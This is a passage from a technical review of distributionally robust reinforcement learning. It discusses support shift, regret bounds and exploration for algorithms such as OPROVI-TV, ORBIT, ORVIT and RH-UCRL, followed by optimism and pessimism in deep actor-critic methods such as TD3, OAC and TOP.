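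Their guarantee for these sets also requires a discount factor γ of at most ρ′, because the increases in probability multiply along a path. With ρ′ = 0.5, each transition can become twice as likely, so a path of 20 transitions can become about a million times as likely. A discount factor of 0.5 offsets this by reducing a reward at the end of the path to about a millionth of its size.

This requirement is demanding. An agent with γ = 0.5 hardly plans ahead, since a reward ten steps away is weighted at about a thousandth of its value. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee holds only if no transition becomes more than about 1 percent more likely. The set also excludes new kinds of event, and it is hard to know in advance that none will occur in deployment.

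Sets that measure distance by the χ² or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also exclude unseen transitions, because both divergences become infinite when a kernel gives positive probability to a transition that is impossible in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, use these sets without fail-states and remark that rarely visited states do not cause problems with these sets.

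That remark seems too strong. Suppose an agent must make ten moves in a row to reach a bad state, and each move has probability 1/4 in training. A χ² set of radius 1 allows each probability to rise to 0.68. The agent then reaches the bad state in 2.2 percent of episodes under the worst kernel, but only about once in a million episodes in training, so it has almost no data on a state that matters for its robust value.

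In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), the same three researchers extend online robust learning to large problems, where the agent estimates values with a neural network or another flexible function. They again assume that the worst kernel includes only transitions seen in training. They say this involves no loss of generality, although it rules out Lu and colleagues' example. They note that without the assumption, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially.

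### Measuring the mismatch

In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider how often training reaches a state instead of whether it does. For a given policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the policy's worst kernel by the probability of being there in training. The largest ratio over all policies, steps and states is the supremal visitation ratio, C.

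If the environment does not change, C is 1. In Lu and colleagues' example, C is infinite because the agent reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 under the worst kernel but never reaches it in training. In the ten-move example, the bad state alone makes C at least about 23,000.

For a problem of fixed size, He and colleagues prove that robust regret can be kept to order √(CK), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to C.

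They construct especially hard problems for total-variation, χ² and KL sets. With A actions, C equals 4^A and robust regret is at least of order 2^A × √K. With ten actions, C is about a million and the factor 2^A is about a thousand. These constructions also show that χ² and KL sets are not always safe from rare states.

The ratio also explains how fail-states help. For a total-variation set with a fail-state, He and colleagues prove that the worst kernel never makes a transition to any state other than the fail-state more likely than in training. A state that is rare in training therefore stays rare in the worst case, and the agent's actions in the fail-state make no difference. They point out that this property does not hold for χ² and KL sets.

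He and colleagues tested the effect of C in a small problem with six states, ten actions and three steps. In training, the agent reaches a decision state with probability β and otherwise receives a reward of 0.5. In the decision state, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and each of the other nine does with probability 1/2. With a radius of 1/3, the worst kernel lowers these probabilities to 1/2 and 1/6 and raises the chance of reaching the decision state to β + 1/3. The ratio C is then 3 + 1/β.

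The agent trained for 1,000 episodes. With β = 0.1, C is 13 and the agent visits the decision state about 100 times on average, or ten times per action if it divides the visits evenly. With β = 0.001, C is 1,003 and the agent visits the state once on average. The best policy has a robust value of 0.5 for every β, and choosing a wrong action lowers that value by at least 0.11. In 50 repetitions, the gap in value between the learned policies and the best one grew as β decreased, as the theory predicts. The experiment isolates the effect well but does not show how large C is in realistic tasks.

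C is small only if training visits every state that the worst case would visit, and visits it reasonably often. This has to hold for every policy, including bad ones. A designer usually cannot check this in advance, because both probabilities depend on the unknown kernel. The designer can still lower the ratio by starting some training episodes in states that deployment might reach. In Lu and colleagues' example, if one episode in ten started in the bad state at the second step, the agent would quickly learn which action is better. This works only for states that the designer can think of and create.

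Dong and colleagues earlier claimed regret of order √K for total-variation sets, assuming that every transition has positive probability in training. Both Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues report essential errors in the proof. Positive probability alone does not ensure that the agent visits a state often enough to learn about it.

### When several agents learn together

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to games in which several agents act at once. Each agent has its own rewards and uncertainty set. The aim is an equilibrium, where no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. Regret in an episode is the largest gain that any agent could still get from such a change.

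Support shift again makes regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. With a total-variation set, Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which regret is at least of order

ρK × min(H, N)

where N is the number of joint actions, meaning combinations of one action per agent. They avoid this problem by assuming that each agent has its own fail-states, where it earns nothing and which the game never leaves. This asks more of a real task than a single agent's fail-state does. A delivery robot that breaks down may earn nothing from then on, but the game must also never return to a state where that robot earns reward, even if the other robots keep working.

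The second obstacle remains even when training covers every state the worst case can reach. Farhat and colleagues construct another game in which regret over K episodes is at least of order √(KN), where N is the number of joint actions. The average regret per episode still falls, so the agents can learn, but N grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has four actions, going from five agents to ten doubles the individual actions from 20 to 40 but raises the joint actions from 1,024 to about a million, so the number of episodes needed for the same accuracy can increase a thousandfold.

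In ordinary games, some algorithms avoid this growth because each agent can estimate how well its own actions do directly from the rewards and states it observes. A robust agent must also work out which transition kernel would be worst. Farhat and colleagues argue that this requires knowing the next-state distribution for every joint action, so the agents must explore every combination of actions.

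Lu and colleagues study a related case in which the learner controls one player and faces an opponent who may adapt between episodes. They require the lowest robust value to be zero for every pair of policies, which a shared fail-state ensures. Their regret bound also grows with the square root of the number of joint actions. Treating the changing environment as part of the opponent would ignore a difference in information, because the opponent must choose without seeing the learner's current action, whereas the worst kernel can differ for every combination of actions.

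This second obstacle may not exist in every robust game. Farhat and colleagues' lower bound shows only that it exists in some, though they say the dependence on joint actions may be unavoidable in general. Some methods with a generative model depend on the sum of the agents' action counts instead of the product, but they use specially structured uncertainty sets. One earlier online method also avoids the product, but it assumes access to a procedure that already supplies accurate worst-case values, which the agents would otherwise have to explore to learn.

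## Optimistic learning of a worst-case value

OPROVI-TV, by Lu and colleagues, is an algorithm for agents that train in one environment and will work in another. It is pessimistic about the change of environment and optimistic about whatever the agent has not yet measured. Each action's score is its estimated worst-case value plus a bonus for missing data. The bonus shrinks as the agent collects data, but the score still accounts for the worst case.

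To avoid support shift, the algorithm relies on vanishing minimal value, the condition that the lowest robust value of any state is zero.

### How OPROVI-TV plans an episode

The agent trains for K episodes of H steps each. It knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition kernel. Before each episode it computes an estimate P̂ of the kernel from observed frequencies, as UCBVI does. If it has never tried an action in some state, it gives all S next states the same probability. It keeps separate counts for each step of the episode because the kernel may differ from step to step.

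The agent then works backwards from the last step. At each state and action it calculates the worst average next value within total-variation distance ρ of the estimate:

W(V) = max over η from 0 to H of [ (1 − ρ)η − E(η − V)₊ ]

This is the dual formula from the first section with the lowest value set to zero, and E is now the average under P̂. Suppose an action has led to a state worth 8 in 80 percent of trials and to a state worth 3 in the other 20 percent. With ρ = 0.1, the worst kernel moves probability 0.1 from the better state to a state worth 0, which gives 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, compared with an ordinary average of 7.0. The formula gives the same worst-case value at η = 8, since 0.9 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.2.

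Setting the lowest value to zero, rather than taking it from the agent's own estimates, matters because training may never reach the fail-state. The agent would then have no data on that state, and its optimistic estimate would stay at the maximum. A worst case based on such estimates could be much too mild.

The agent carries two values through this calculation, an upper one and a lower one:

Q_up(s,a) = min{ r(s,a) + W(V_up) + bonus, min{H, 1/ρ} }

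Q_low(s,a) = max{ r(s,a) + W(V_low) − bonus, 0 }

In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q_up. V_up and V_low are the upper and lower values of that action, and the agent uses them at the step before. With high probability, V_up is at least the best robust value, and V_low is at most the robust value of the agent's chosen policy.

The bonus has four parts:

√(c₁L × Var / N) + (2/H) × E[V_up − V_low] + c₂H²SL / N + 1/√K

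Var is the variance, under P̂, of the midpoint between V_up and V_low at the next state. N is the number of visits to the state–action pair, or 1 if there are none. L is a logarithm of the problem's size, and c₁ and c₂ are sufficiently large constants. The first part is a multiple of the standard error of the next value. The second raises the score of actions that lead to states whose values are still uncertain. The third allows for the unreliability of the variance estimate in small samples, and the last is a small extra amount that goes to zero in long runs.

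Suppose the agent can choose between action A from the example and action B, each with an immediate reward of 0.5. A has a worst-case average of 6.2 and a bonus of 0.1, so it scores 0.5 + 6.2 + 0.1 = 6.8. The agent has tried B much less often, and B led to the better state in only 75 percent of trials. B's worst-case average is 5.95, but its bonus of 0.8 raises its score to 7.25, so the agent tries B. If the estimate for B holds, the agent returns to A once B's bonus falls below 0.35. Using the worst case also lowers each action's score by 0.8, however many times the agent tries it.

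After planning, the agent follows its policy for one episode in the training environment, adds the new transitions to its counts and plans again. When training ends, the algorithm returns one of its K policies at random. This standard method turns a bound on total regret into a guarantee for a single policy, because the returned policy's expected loss is the average loss over all episodes. In practice a designer would probably prefer a late policy, or the one with the highest V_low, because the random draw may return an early one.

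### Why the optimism works

The loss in an episode is the best robust value minus the robust value of the agent's policy, so it is at most V_up − V_low at the starting state. As with ordinary optimistic algorithms, a wide gap means the agent has too little data somewhere along the policy's path.

In a robust problem, this could be the path under the worst kernel, where the agent collects no data. Vanishing minimal value avoids this difficulty because the worst kernel then makes no state more likely than in training, except one where the agent's choices make no difference. Any gap that matters in the worst case therefore lies on a path that the agent follows at least as often in training as under the worst kernel, so the episode supplies data that narrow the gap.

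Leaving out logarithms and terms that do not grow with K, Lu and colleagues prove that robust regret is at most of order

√( min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SAK )

where A is the number of actions. It follows that the agent can find a policy within ε of the best robust value after about

min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA / ε²

episodes, if ε is small enough. With ρ = 0 this is H³SA/ε², which is the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary tasks need no extra condition, since adding an isolated fail-state does not change them.

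### Why more robustness can need fewer episodes

The bound falls as ρ rises. With H = 100, the factor min{H, 1/ρ} is 100 without robustness and 10 with ρ = 0.1, so the robust task needs a tenth as many episodes for the same accuracy.

The reason is that the worst kernel shortens the future. At every step it sends the agent to a state worth nothing with probability ρ, so a reward t steps ahead counts only (1 − ρ)^t as much. With ρ = 0.1, a reward 50 steps away keeps about half a percent of its value. The most that any policy can earn in the worst case is

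1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + … = (1 − (1 − ρ)^H) / ρ

which is just under 10 for H = 100, compared with 100 in the nominal environment. Errors in the agent's picture of the distant future hardly affect such a value, so it needs less data about it. The radius acts like a discount factor of 1 − ρ.

The saving depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms, and it arises because the robust task has a smaller maximum value. An error of 1 is 1 percent of the maximum when ρ = 0 but 10 percent when ρ = 0.1. Staying within 1 percent of the maximum therefore requires ε = 1 in the ordinary task and ε = 0.1 in the robust one. The bound is then 100 × H²SA episodes for the ordinary task and 1,000 × H²SA, ten times as many, for the robust one.

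The saving also depends on vanishing minimal value. Without it, the lower bound on robust regret is of order ρHK, which rises with ρ. He and colleagues likewise note that a larger radius tends to increase regret in their setting, because it raises the supremal visitation ratio C. This ratio measures how much more often the agent reaches a state in the worst case than in training. Suppose the state with the lowest value has a probability of 1 percent in training, and the agent must still act well there. A radius of 0.1 can raise that probability to 11 percent and a radius of 0.3 to 31 percent, so the state's ratio rises from 11 to 31. If this state determines C, the agent would need almost three times as many episodes by their bound.

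### A disputed earlier proof

*Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022), by Dong and colleagues, presented an earlier algorithm that also combined optimism with a worst-case value. The algorithm's proof is in dispute. Lu and colleagues report that it misuses one of the paper's lemmas.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) nevertheless published the paper at a conference as *Online Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, and they still claim in its abstract the first regret bound for online robust problems. According to He and colleagues, who cite the conference version, the proofs of two lemmas have essential flaws. Lu and colleagues still call the claimed regret invalid in their July 2026 revision. The algorithm may work well in practice, but its regret bound should not count as established.

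### Other uncertainty sets

ORBIT, an algorithm by He and colleagues, follows the same plan of counting, applying a robust backup, adding a bonus and acting on the result, but it keeps only an upper value. Its analysis assumes that C is not too large instead of requiring a fail-state, which lets it cover χ² and KL sets as well as total variation.

ORBIT can also replace the uncertainty set with a penalty. The worst kernel may then be anything, but the adversary pays β times its divergence from the nominal kernel. With the KL divergence, the worst average has a simple formula:

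−β × ln E[exp(−V/β)]

For action A, with next values of 8 and 3 and β = 5, this gives 6.5, compared with the ordinary average of 7.0. The penalty makes the backup easy to compute, but the bonus contains a factor of e^(H/β). With β = 5, this factor is about 7 for a ten-step task and about 500 million for a 100-step one.

ORBIT's wider scope makes its bounds looser. For total-variation sets, its bound is about CS³AH⁴/ε² episodes. Even when the environment does not change (C = 1), this is S²H times OPROVI-TV's bound, or 10,000 times with ten states and 100 steps per episode. The bound is larger partly because ORBIT's bonus uses the largest possible value, H, while OPROVI-TV's uses the estimated variance.

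He and colleagues compared ORBIT with a non-robust version in two sets of simulations. In a small task with five states, five actions and three steps, the non-robust policy's performance fell sharply as the test environment moved away from the training one. All the robust policies outperformed it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6 on their scale. On FrozenLake, the robust versions did better than the non-robust one in most of the changed environments.

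*ORVIT* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) handles χ² and KL sets with an algorithm much closer in design to OPROVI-TV. Like OPROVI-TV, it keeps upper and lower values, and its bonus for χ² sets also uses the variance. The algorithm was called RVI-f in the first version of the paper and was renamed in November 2025.

A χ² set with a small radius ρ gives a particularly simple backup, because the worst-case average is the ordinary average minus √ρ times the standard deviation of the next value. For action A, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 2, so a radius of 0.05 gives 7 − √0.05 × 2 ≈ 6.55. The worst-case kernel raises the probability of the poorer state from 20 to 29 percent.

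The three algorithms have these bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ρ is the radius of the set, and p is the smallest positive transition probability in training. Values of ρ are not comparable across different sets.

| Algorithm | Uncertainty set | Condition | Episodes for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPROVI-TV | Total variation | Lowest robust value is zero | min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA / ε² |
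| ORBIT | Total variation | C is limited | C × H⁴S³A / ε² |
| ORBIT | χ² | C is limited | (1 + √ρ)² × C × H⁴S³A / ε² |
| ORBIT | KL | C is limited, p is known | (1 + H√S/(ρp))² × C × H²SA / ε² |
| ORVIT | χ² | None stated | (1 + ρ) × H⁴SA / ε² |
| ORVIT | KL | p is positive | e^(2H²) × H⁴SA / (pρ²ε²) |

Ghosh and colleagues state their results in individual steps, not episodes, which adds another factor of H. The table converts them.

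### Does ORVIT avoid the coverage problem?

ORVIT's bound for χ² sets stands out in the table because it neither assumes a fail-state nor depends on the ratio C. Ghosh and colleagues present this as a major advantage over both earlier algorithms. However, the bound is hard to reconcile with the lower bound of order √(CK) that He and colleagues prove for χ² sets and others.

A longer version of the ten-move example from the previous section shows the conflict. Suppose m moves in a row, each with probability 1/4 in training, lead to a state where the agent must choose between two actions. All other paths lead to a better outcome, so the worst kernel makes the agent more likely to reach this state. With a χ² radius of 1, it can raise the probability of each move to 0.68.

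In K training episodes, the agent sees the result of its choice about K × 0.25^m times, so it cannot reliably detect a difference between the actions smaller than about 2^m/√K. Under the worst kernel, it reaches the state with probability 0.68^m, so choosing the wrong action when they differ by that much loses about 0.68^m × 2^m/√K per episode. The total loss over K episodes is of order 1.37^m × √K, once K is large enough for the difference to be a valid probability.

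This grows exponentially with the number of moves, but ORVIT's bound grows only as H²√((1 + ρ)SA) × √K. With 100 moves, the factor in front of √K is more than 10¹³ in the example and about 200,000 in the bound. Logarithms or ordinary constants cannot explain such a large gap. The χ² bound therefore cannot hold for every problem without a condition on how well training covers the worst case, such as a limit on C.

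The KL bound avoids this problem only because it is so large. For ten-step episodes, e^(2H²) is about 10⁸⁷, so the bound gives no information about any run a computer could carry out.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove lower bounds and conclude that ORVIT is nearly optimal. For χ² sets, the lower bound on regret is of order √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK), the same as their upper bound. This lower bound cannot hold for very small radii, because the problem then approaches ordinary reinforcement learning, where √(H³SAK) is achievable. For KL sets, the paper gives the lower bound in two forms, one with p in the denominator and one with 1 − p. If p is 0.01, the two forms differ by a factor of about 10, so it is unclear how closely the upper and lower bounds match, even apart from the exponential.

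The experiments do not depend on these theorems. Ghosh and colleagues tested ORVIT on FrozenLake and on the Gambler's problem, in which the agent repeatedly decides how much to bet. They used episodes of 40 and 80 steps and a radius of 0.05 for χ² sets and 0.1 for KL sets, and they averaged the results over ten runs. ORVIT had lower robust regret than both UCBVI and ORBIT over about 2,000 episodes, and its advantage over UCBVI was larger in the longer episodes.

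These runs must have used much smaller bonuses than the theory suggests. On a 16-state FrozenLake with 80 steps and c₂ = 1, one part of the χ² bonus would still be about 50,000 after 2,000 visits, even though no value can exceed 80. Every action would have the same score, so the agent could not learn. The results therefore support the general design, but not the bonus used in the proof.

### Larger problems

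Where there are too many states to count visits, one alternative describes each state–action pair by d features and assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in them. Liu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm for this case whose average loss after K episodes is of order

dH × min{H, 1/ρ} / √K

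The number of states does not appear in the bound. A larger radius ρ again reduces the absolute loss, and more strongly than in OPROVI-TV. The number of episodes needed is proportional to the square of min{H, 1/ρ}, so with H = 100, a radius of 0.1 reduces it by a factor of 100, compared with 10 in OPROVI-TV.

With neural networks and other flexible functions, there is no feature-based formula for how uncertain each action is, so optimism has to take a different form. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) proposes an optimistic method for several agents that learn together. Its algorithm, RoMEX-φ, measures how badly each candidate value function violates the robust Bellman equation on the training data. It subtracts a penalty for these violations from the payoffs the function predicts, then looks for an equilibrium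 of the resulting game. The agents can therefore act on an optimistic value function as long as it is consistent with the data.

To measure the violations, RoMEX-φ needs the worst-case average at every state and joint action. It computes this average with the dual formula, replacing η with a function from a second collection. One function gives the right η for every state and joint action, so the algorithm does not have to solve a separate problem at each state.

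Regret grows as √K, apart from an error term that measures how well the second collection can represent η. The bound contains a coefficient for how well a small error on past data guarantees a small error on the policies the agents try next, but it does not explicitly contain the number of states or joint actions. If the agents' situations have much in common, this coefficient can be small even when the number of joint actions is very large.

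Farhat and colleagues' lower bound of order √(KN), where N is the number of joint actions, still applies, so the coefficient or another term must grow with N in the games they constructed. RoMEX-φ helps when the problem has structure that the chosen functions can capture.

The theory also requires the uncertainty set to exclude transitions that never occur in training, or an equivalent condition for total variation. Function approximation lets the agent generalise between similar states, but it gives no information about a state unlike any the agent has seen. In Ghosh and colleagues' simulations with total-variation sets, RoMEX-φ withstood changes in the transition probabilities much better than its non-robust counterpart, and nearly as well as a robust method that used exact tables.

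### An adversary that takes part in training

All these algorithms estimate values under the worst kernel but collect data only from the nominal one. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) instead proposes RH-UCRL, an algorithm that lets an adversary act during training. The adversary's actions represent possible changes in the environment, such as a push to a robot or a change in the floor's friction. The learner controls both the agent and the adversary in training, but only the agent in deployment.

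The learner has a model of how the next state depends on the actions of the agent and the adversary, with a band of uncertainty around its predictions. The agent chooses its policy as if the true dynamics were the most favourable to it within that band, while still expecting the adversary to respond as harmfully as it can. The adversary then chooses its response to that policy as if the true dynamics were the worst for the agent within the band.

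For example, suppose that the adversary can push a robot left or right, and that the data allow these ranges for the values of two policies:

| Policy | Value if pushed left | Value if pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 to 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Y | 5.5 to 6 | 5 to 6.5 |

At the upper ends of the ranges, X is worth at least 7 and Y at least 6 whichever way the adversary pushes, so the agent chooses X. The adversary uses the lower ends of X's ranges and pushes right, where the value could be as low as 4. The next episode therefore tests X against the push whose effect is least certain. If the new data narrow the range for that push to 4.5 to 5, the optimistic score of X falls to 5 and the agent switches to Y.

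A purely cautious agent would have chosen Y from the beginning, because Y's lowest value is 5 and X's is 4. That choice would have been right here, but if X had really been worth 7 against both pushes, the agent would never have found out. RH-UCRL uses optimistic estimates to choose promising policies and pessimistic estimates to choose the adversary's actions, so it tests those policies where they are most likely to fail. After training, it returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value among those it has tried.

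This arrangement also deals with support shift, since the adversary takes the agent to the states that the worst case would reach. However, the designer must be able to produce the changes in training. That is easy in a simulator with adjustable friction and possible with a real robot that a mechanical arm can push, but a company cannot cause a collapse in demand to train its ordering policy. RH-UCRL also covers only the changes that the designer has given the adversary as actions.

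Curi and colleagues proved a regret bound for RH-UCRL and tested a neural network version on simulated control tasks, where it outperformed the other robust deep learning methods of the time. The guarantee depends on an accurate uncertainty band, which neural networks do not reliably provide. Prajapat and colleagues' method for safe exploration also depends on an accurate band.

### When the agent learns in the real world

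Song and colleagues' objection that exploration bonuses are largest early in learning applies to OPROVI-TV. The agent learns a robust policy, but the policy it follows while learning is not robust. An untried action gets the highest possible score, min{H, 1/ρ}, however dangerous it is. Suppose a task has ten states, two actions and ten steps, training lasts 10,000 episodes, and ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and c₂ = 1. The small-sample part of the bonus is then about 29,000/N. If one action leads straight to a fail-state and the other has a robust value of 5, the agent has to take the fatal action about 5,800 times at that step before this part of the bonus alone falls to 5.

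The regret bound also guarantees little early in training. For the same task, it is about 141 × √K over K episodes, with a constant of 1 and without the logarithm. No policy can lose more than 6.5 per episode in robust value, and the bound doesn't improve on this limit until about episode 470, or about episode 200,000 with the logarithm included. Robust regret also excludes damage during training, since it measures how each policy would perform under the worst kernel rather than what happens while the agent tries it.

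Whether this matters depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, a crash costs some computing time and the next episode starts afresh. The agent can crash thousands of times to learn a policy that will be careful in deployment, and caution during training would only slow it down. Lu and colleagues' warehouse application shows how much their guarantee relies on cheap episodes. Its bound on the number of episodes is of order

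min{H, 1/ρ} × H²(B + I)Q / ε²

where I is the warehouse's capacity, B the largest permitted backlog and Q the largest order. With weekly orders for a year, I = 50, B = 10, Q = 20 and ρ = 0.05, getting within 0.3 of the best robust value takes about 700 million simulated years, leaving out constants and logarithms. A practical algorithm would probably need far fewer, but no company could run even a small fraction of them with real stock.

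In the real world, every failed experiment has consequences, and some cannot be undone. Song and colleagues consider this case, in which the agent learns in the environment where it has to perform. OPROVI-TV was not designed for this case, and robustness to a later change does not make its exploration safe. An agent that learns where it has to perform needs a separate limit on its interaction policy, such as a safe set, a budget or a mentor.

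Many robots fall between the two cases, because they train in a simulator and then continue to learn on real hardware. The designer can use the upper values to explore in the simulator, then switch to the policy with the best lower value before moving to hardware. If the robot keeps learning there, exploration can do real harm, so the designer needs to limit the bonus again.

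## Deep reinforcement learning on hard-exploration benchmarks

RiverSwim has six or ten states, so an agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. Video games and walking robots have far too many states for that, so agents use neural networks to estimate values. This approach, called deep reinforcement learning, has its own exploration benchmarks. Engineers also commonly build pessimism into its algorithms, for reasons unrelated to robustness.

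A deep learning agent can be pessimistic about transitions, for example by planning for an unfavorable transition kernel. It can be pessimistic about values, lowering its network's estimate of an action's value to allow for error from any source. It can also be pessimistic about returns, the total rewards of episodes, and judge a policy mainly by the episodes with the lowest returns, even when it knows the kernel. All three can make an agent avoid unfamiliar actions, but only experiments with pessimism about transitions directly test whether protection against an unknown kernel hinders exploration.

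### DeepSea and Montezuma's Revenge

In a hard-exploration problem, the agent gets its reward only after a long run of actions that look unrewarding. DeepSea reduces this to a grid of N × N cells. The agent starts in the top left corner, drops one row at each step, and chooses to move left or right. It reaches the reward in the bottom right corner only if it moves right every time, so only one of the 2^N action sequences succeeds. In the usual version, each move to the right also incurs a penalty of 0.01/N, so early experience favours moving left.

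With N = 50, DeepSea has about 10¹⁵ action sequences but only 1,275 reachable cells. Over 10,000 episodes, the longest run of moves to the right from the start would typically be about 13 for an agent that acts at random. An agent that learned how the moves work and headed for an unvisited cell in every episode would visit every reachable cell within 1,275 episodes. DeepSea therefore separates agents that plan their exploration over many steps from agents that only add noise to single actions.

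Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game set in a maze of underground rooms. To score its first points, the player has to climb down ladders, get past a rolling skull and collect a key. The player can lose lives through mistakes on the way. Staying on the starting platform is safe but scores nothing. The agent sees only the screen, so it has to work out which situations are new.

According to *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder et al., 2021), Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57, which dates from 2020, switches between exploration strategies as it learns. In a September 2026 comparison of five methods on DeepSea's 50 × 50 grid, two tied for first. One was DEVOTE, which Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had just introduced in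 *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*.

### Why deep learning uses the lower of two estimates

In an actor-critic method, the actor is trained to choose the action to which the critic assigns the highest value. Because the critic makes errors, the actor tends to choose actions that the critic overrates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.54. The Bellman backup trains the critic on its own estimates, so the excess spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.9 and fresh errors of the same size in every state, the excess can build up to 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9) = 13.9.

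In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues introduced TD3, which limits this by training two critics from different random starting weights. The backup uses the lower of their two estimates:

target = r + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' values for the next state and action. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard method from the same year, also takes the minimum and gives the actor an extra reward for keeping its choices random. According to Moskovitz and colleagues, the idea became ubiquitous in the best algorithms for continuous control, the branch of reinforcement learning that deals with tasks such as steering and walking.

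Pessimism based on two critics is pessimism about values. Both critics learn from the same transitions and targets, so the gap between them measures how differently the two networks fitted the data, not the range of transition kernels the data allow. The critics can agree closely about the value of an action the agent has never tried and both be wrong.

### Pessimistic underexploration

The minimum made training more stable, but it also changed which data the agent collects. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes how TD3 and SAC can get stuck. The actor moves towards the action whose lower estimate is highest and narrows its choices around it. If that peak is an error, the agent has to try actions further away to find out, but by then it seldom does. For example, if the actor's steering angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 around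 zero, it will practically never try an angle of 1. The paper calls this pessimistic underexploration and reports it in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. This is similar to a self-confirming trap, except that the agent's mistaken belief is about a value rather than a kernel.

SAC rewards randomness, which keeps the actor's policy from becoming deterministic. But this reward doesn't direct exploration, and the agent tries actions on both sides of its current choice equally often. Ciosek and colleagues consider half of this exploration wasted, because the policy has usually just moved from one side, where the agent already has data.

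Training the actor on an upper estimate would bring the overestimation back, so Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) keeps two policies. The target policy learns from the lower estimate, as in SAC. A separate exploration policy chooses the actions during training and leans towards an upper estimate, which is the critics' average plus a multiple of half the gap between them. Suppose the two critics' estimates are 8 and 10 for action X, and 9.0 and 9.2 for action Y. The lower estimates are 8 and 9.0, so the target policy favors Y. With a multiple of 1, the upper estimates are 10 and 9.2, so the exploration policy leans towards X.

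Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) limits the KL divergence between its exploration policy and its target policy to δ. For a one-dimensional action, the mean action can therefore shift by at most √(2δ) standard deviations, or one standard deviation when δ = 0.5. This limit keeps training stable and makes disastrous actions less likely, but it also keeps exploration close to what the agent already does. OAC has no mechanism for planning a route to a distant, unfamiliar state, which DeepSea requires.

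Ciosek and colleagues tested OAC on simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, so the agent gets useful feedback from the start. On Humanoid, the most difficult task, OAC scored 5,033 and SAC 4,586 when both made four learning updates per round, and the 90 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. OAC was somewhat better on Ant and about equal on Walker, while the HalfCheetah results varied too much to compare the two. In another test, the exploration policy favored the lower estimate instead of the upper one. This hurt performance on Humanoid but made little or no difference elsewhere, so optimism explains only part of OAC's performance.

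The gain on Humanoid was also hard to reproduce. When Moskovitz and colleagues ran OAC and SAC with default settings for a million steps, OAC scored 5,349 and SAC scored 5,315. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, OAC scored 2,896, well below plain TD3's 3,390.

### Learning when to be pessimistic

Moskovitz and colleagues suspected that neither attitude is right for every task. They trained an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same agent. The optimistic one did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper. Their algorithm, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), therefore chooses between the two while it learns. It scores an action by

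average of the two critics + β × (gap between them / √2)

At β = −0.71, this equals the minimum that TD3 uses. TOP chooses between β = −1, which is a little more pessimistic than TD3, and β = 0. Actions X and Y score 7.59 and 8.96 at β = −1, and 9.0 and 9.1 at β = 0. Moskovitz and colleagues call β = 0 optimistic because the critics' average tends to be too high, but this setting gives no bonus for uncertainty, so the agent still prefers Y.

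A bandit algorithm picks one of the two settings at the start of each episode, and both the actor and the critics use it. If the episode's total reward is higher than the previous episode's, the algorithm raises the probability of choosing that setting again, and if it is lower, the algorithm reduces it. The change is larger for a setting that had a low probability, to compensate for it being chosen less often.

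TOP also has critics that predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Moskovitz and colleagues tested the two additions separately, with ten runs of a million steps each. These are the average scores on five of the seven tasks:

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with return distributions | TD3 with the bandit | TOP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
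| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,832 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |

The bandit alone produced more than 80 percent of the total gain on HalfCheetah and Ant, but less than a quarter on Humanoid and Hopper, where most of the gain appeared only with both additions.

During training, the bandit became more optimistic on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. On Ant, it became more pessimistic until about halfway through, then shifted back towards optimism. No fixed setting or one-directional schedule would have reproduced its choices on Ant.

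Moskovitz and colleagues also tested TOP on six tasks in which the agent saw only camera images, and report that it set a new record on five. Their results support this after 500,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps TOP outperformed the earlier methods only on Cheetah, so its advantage is less clear when data are scarce.

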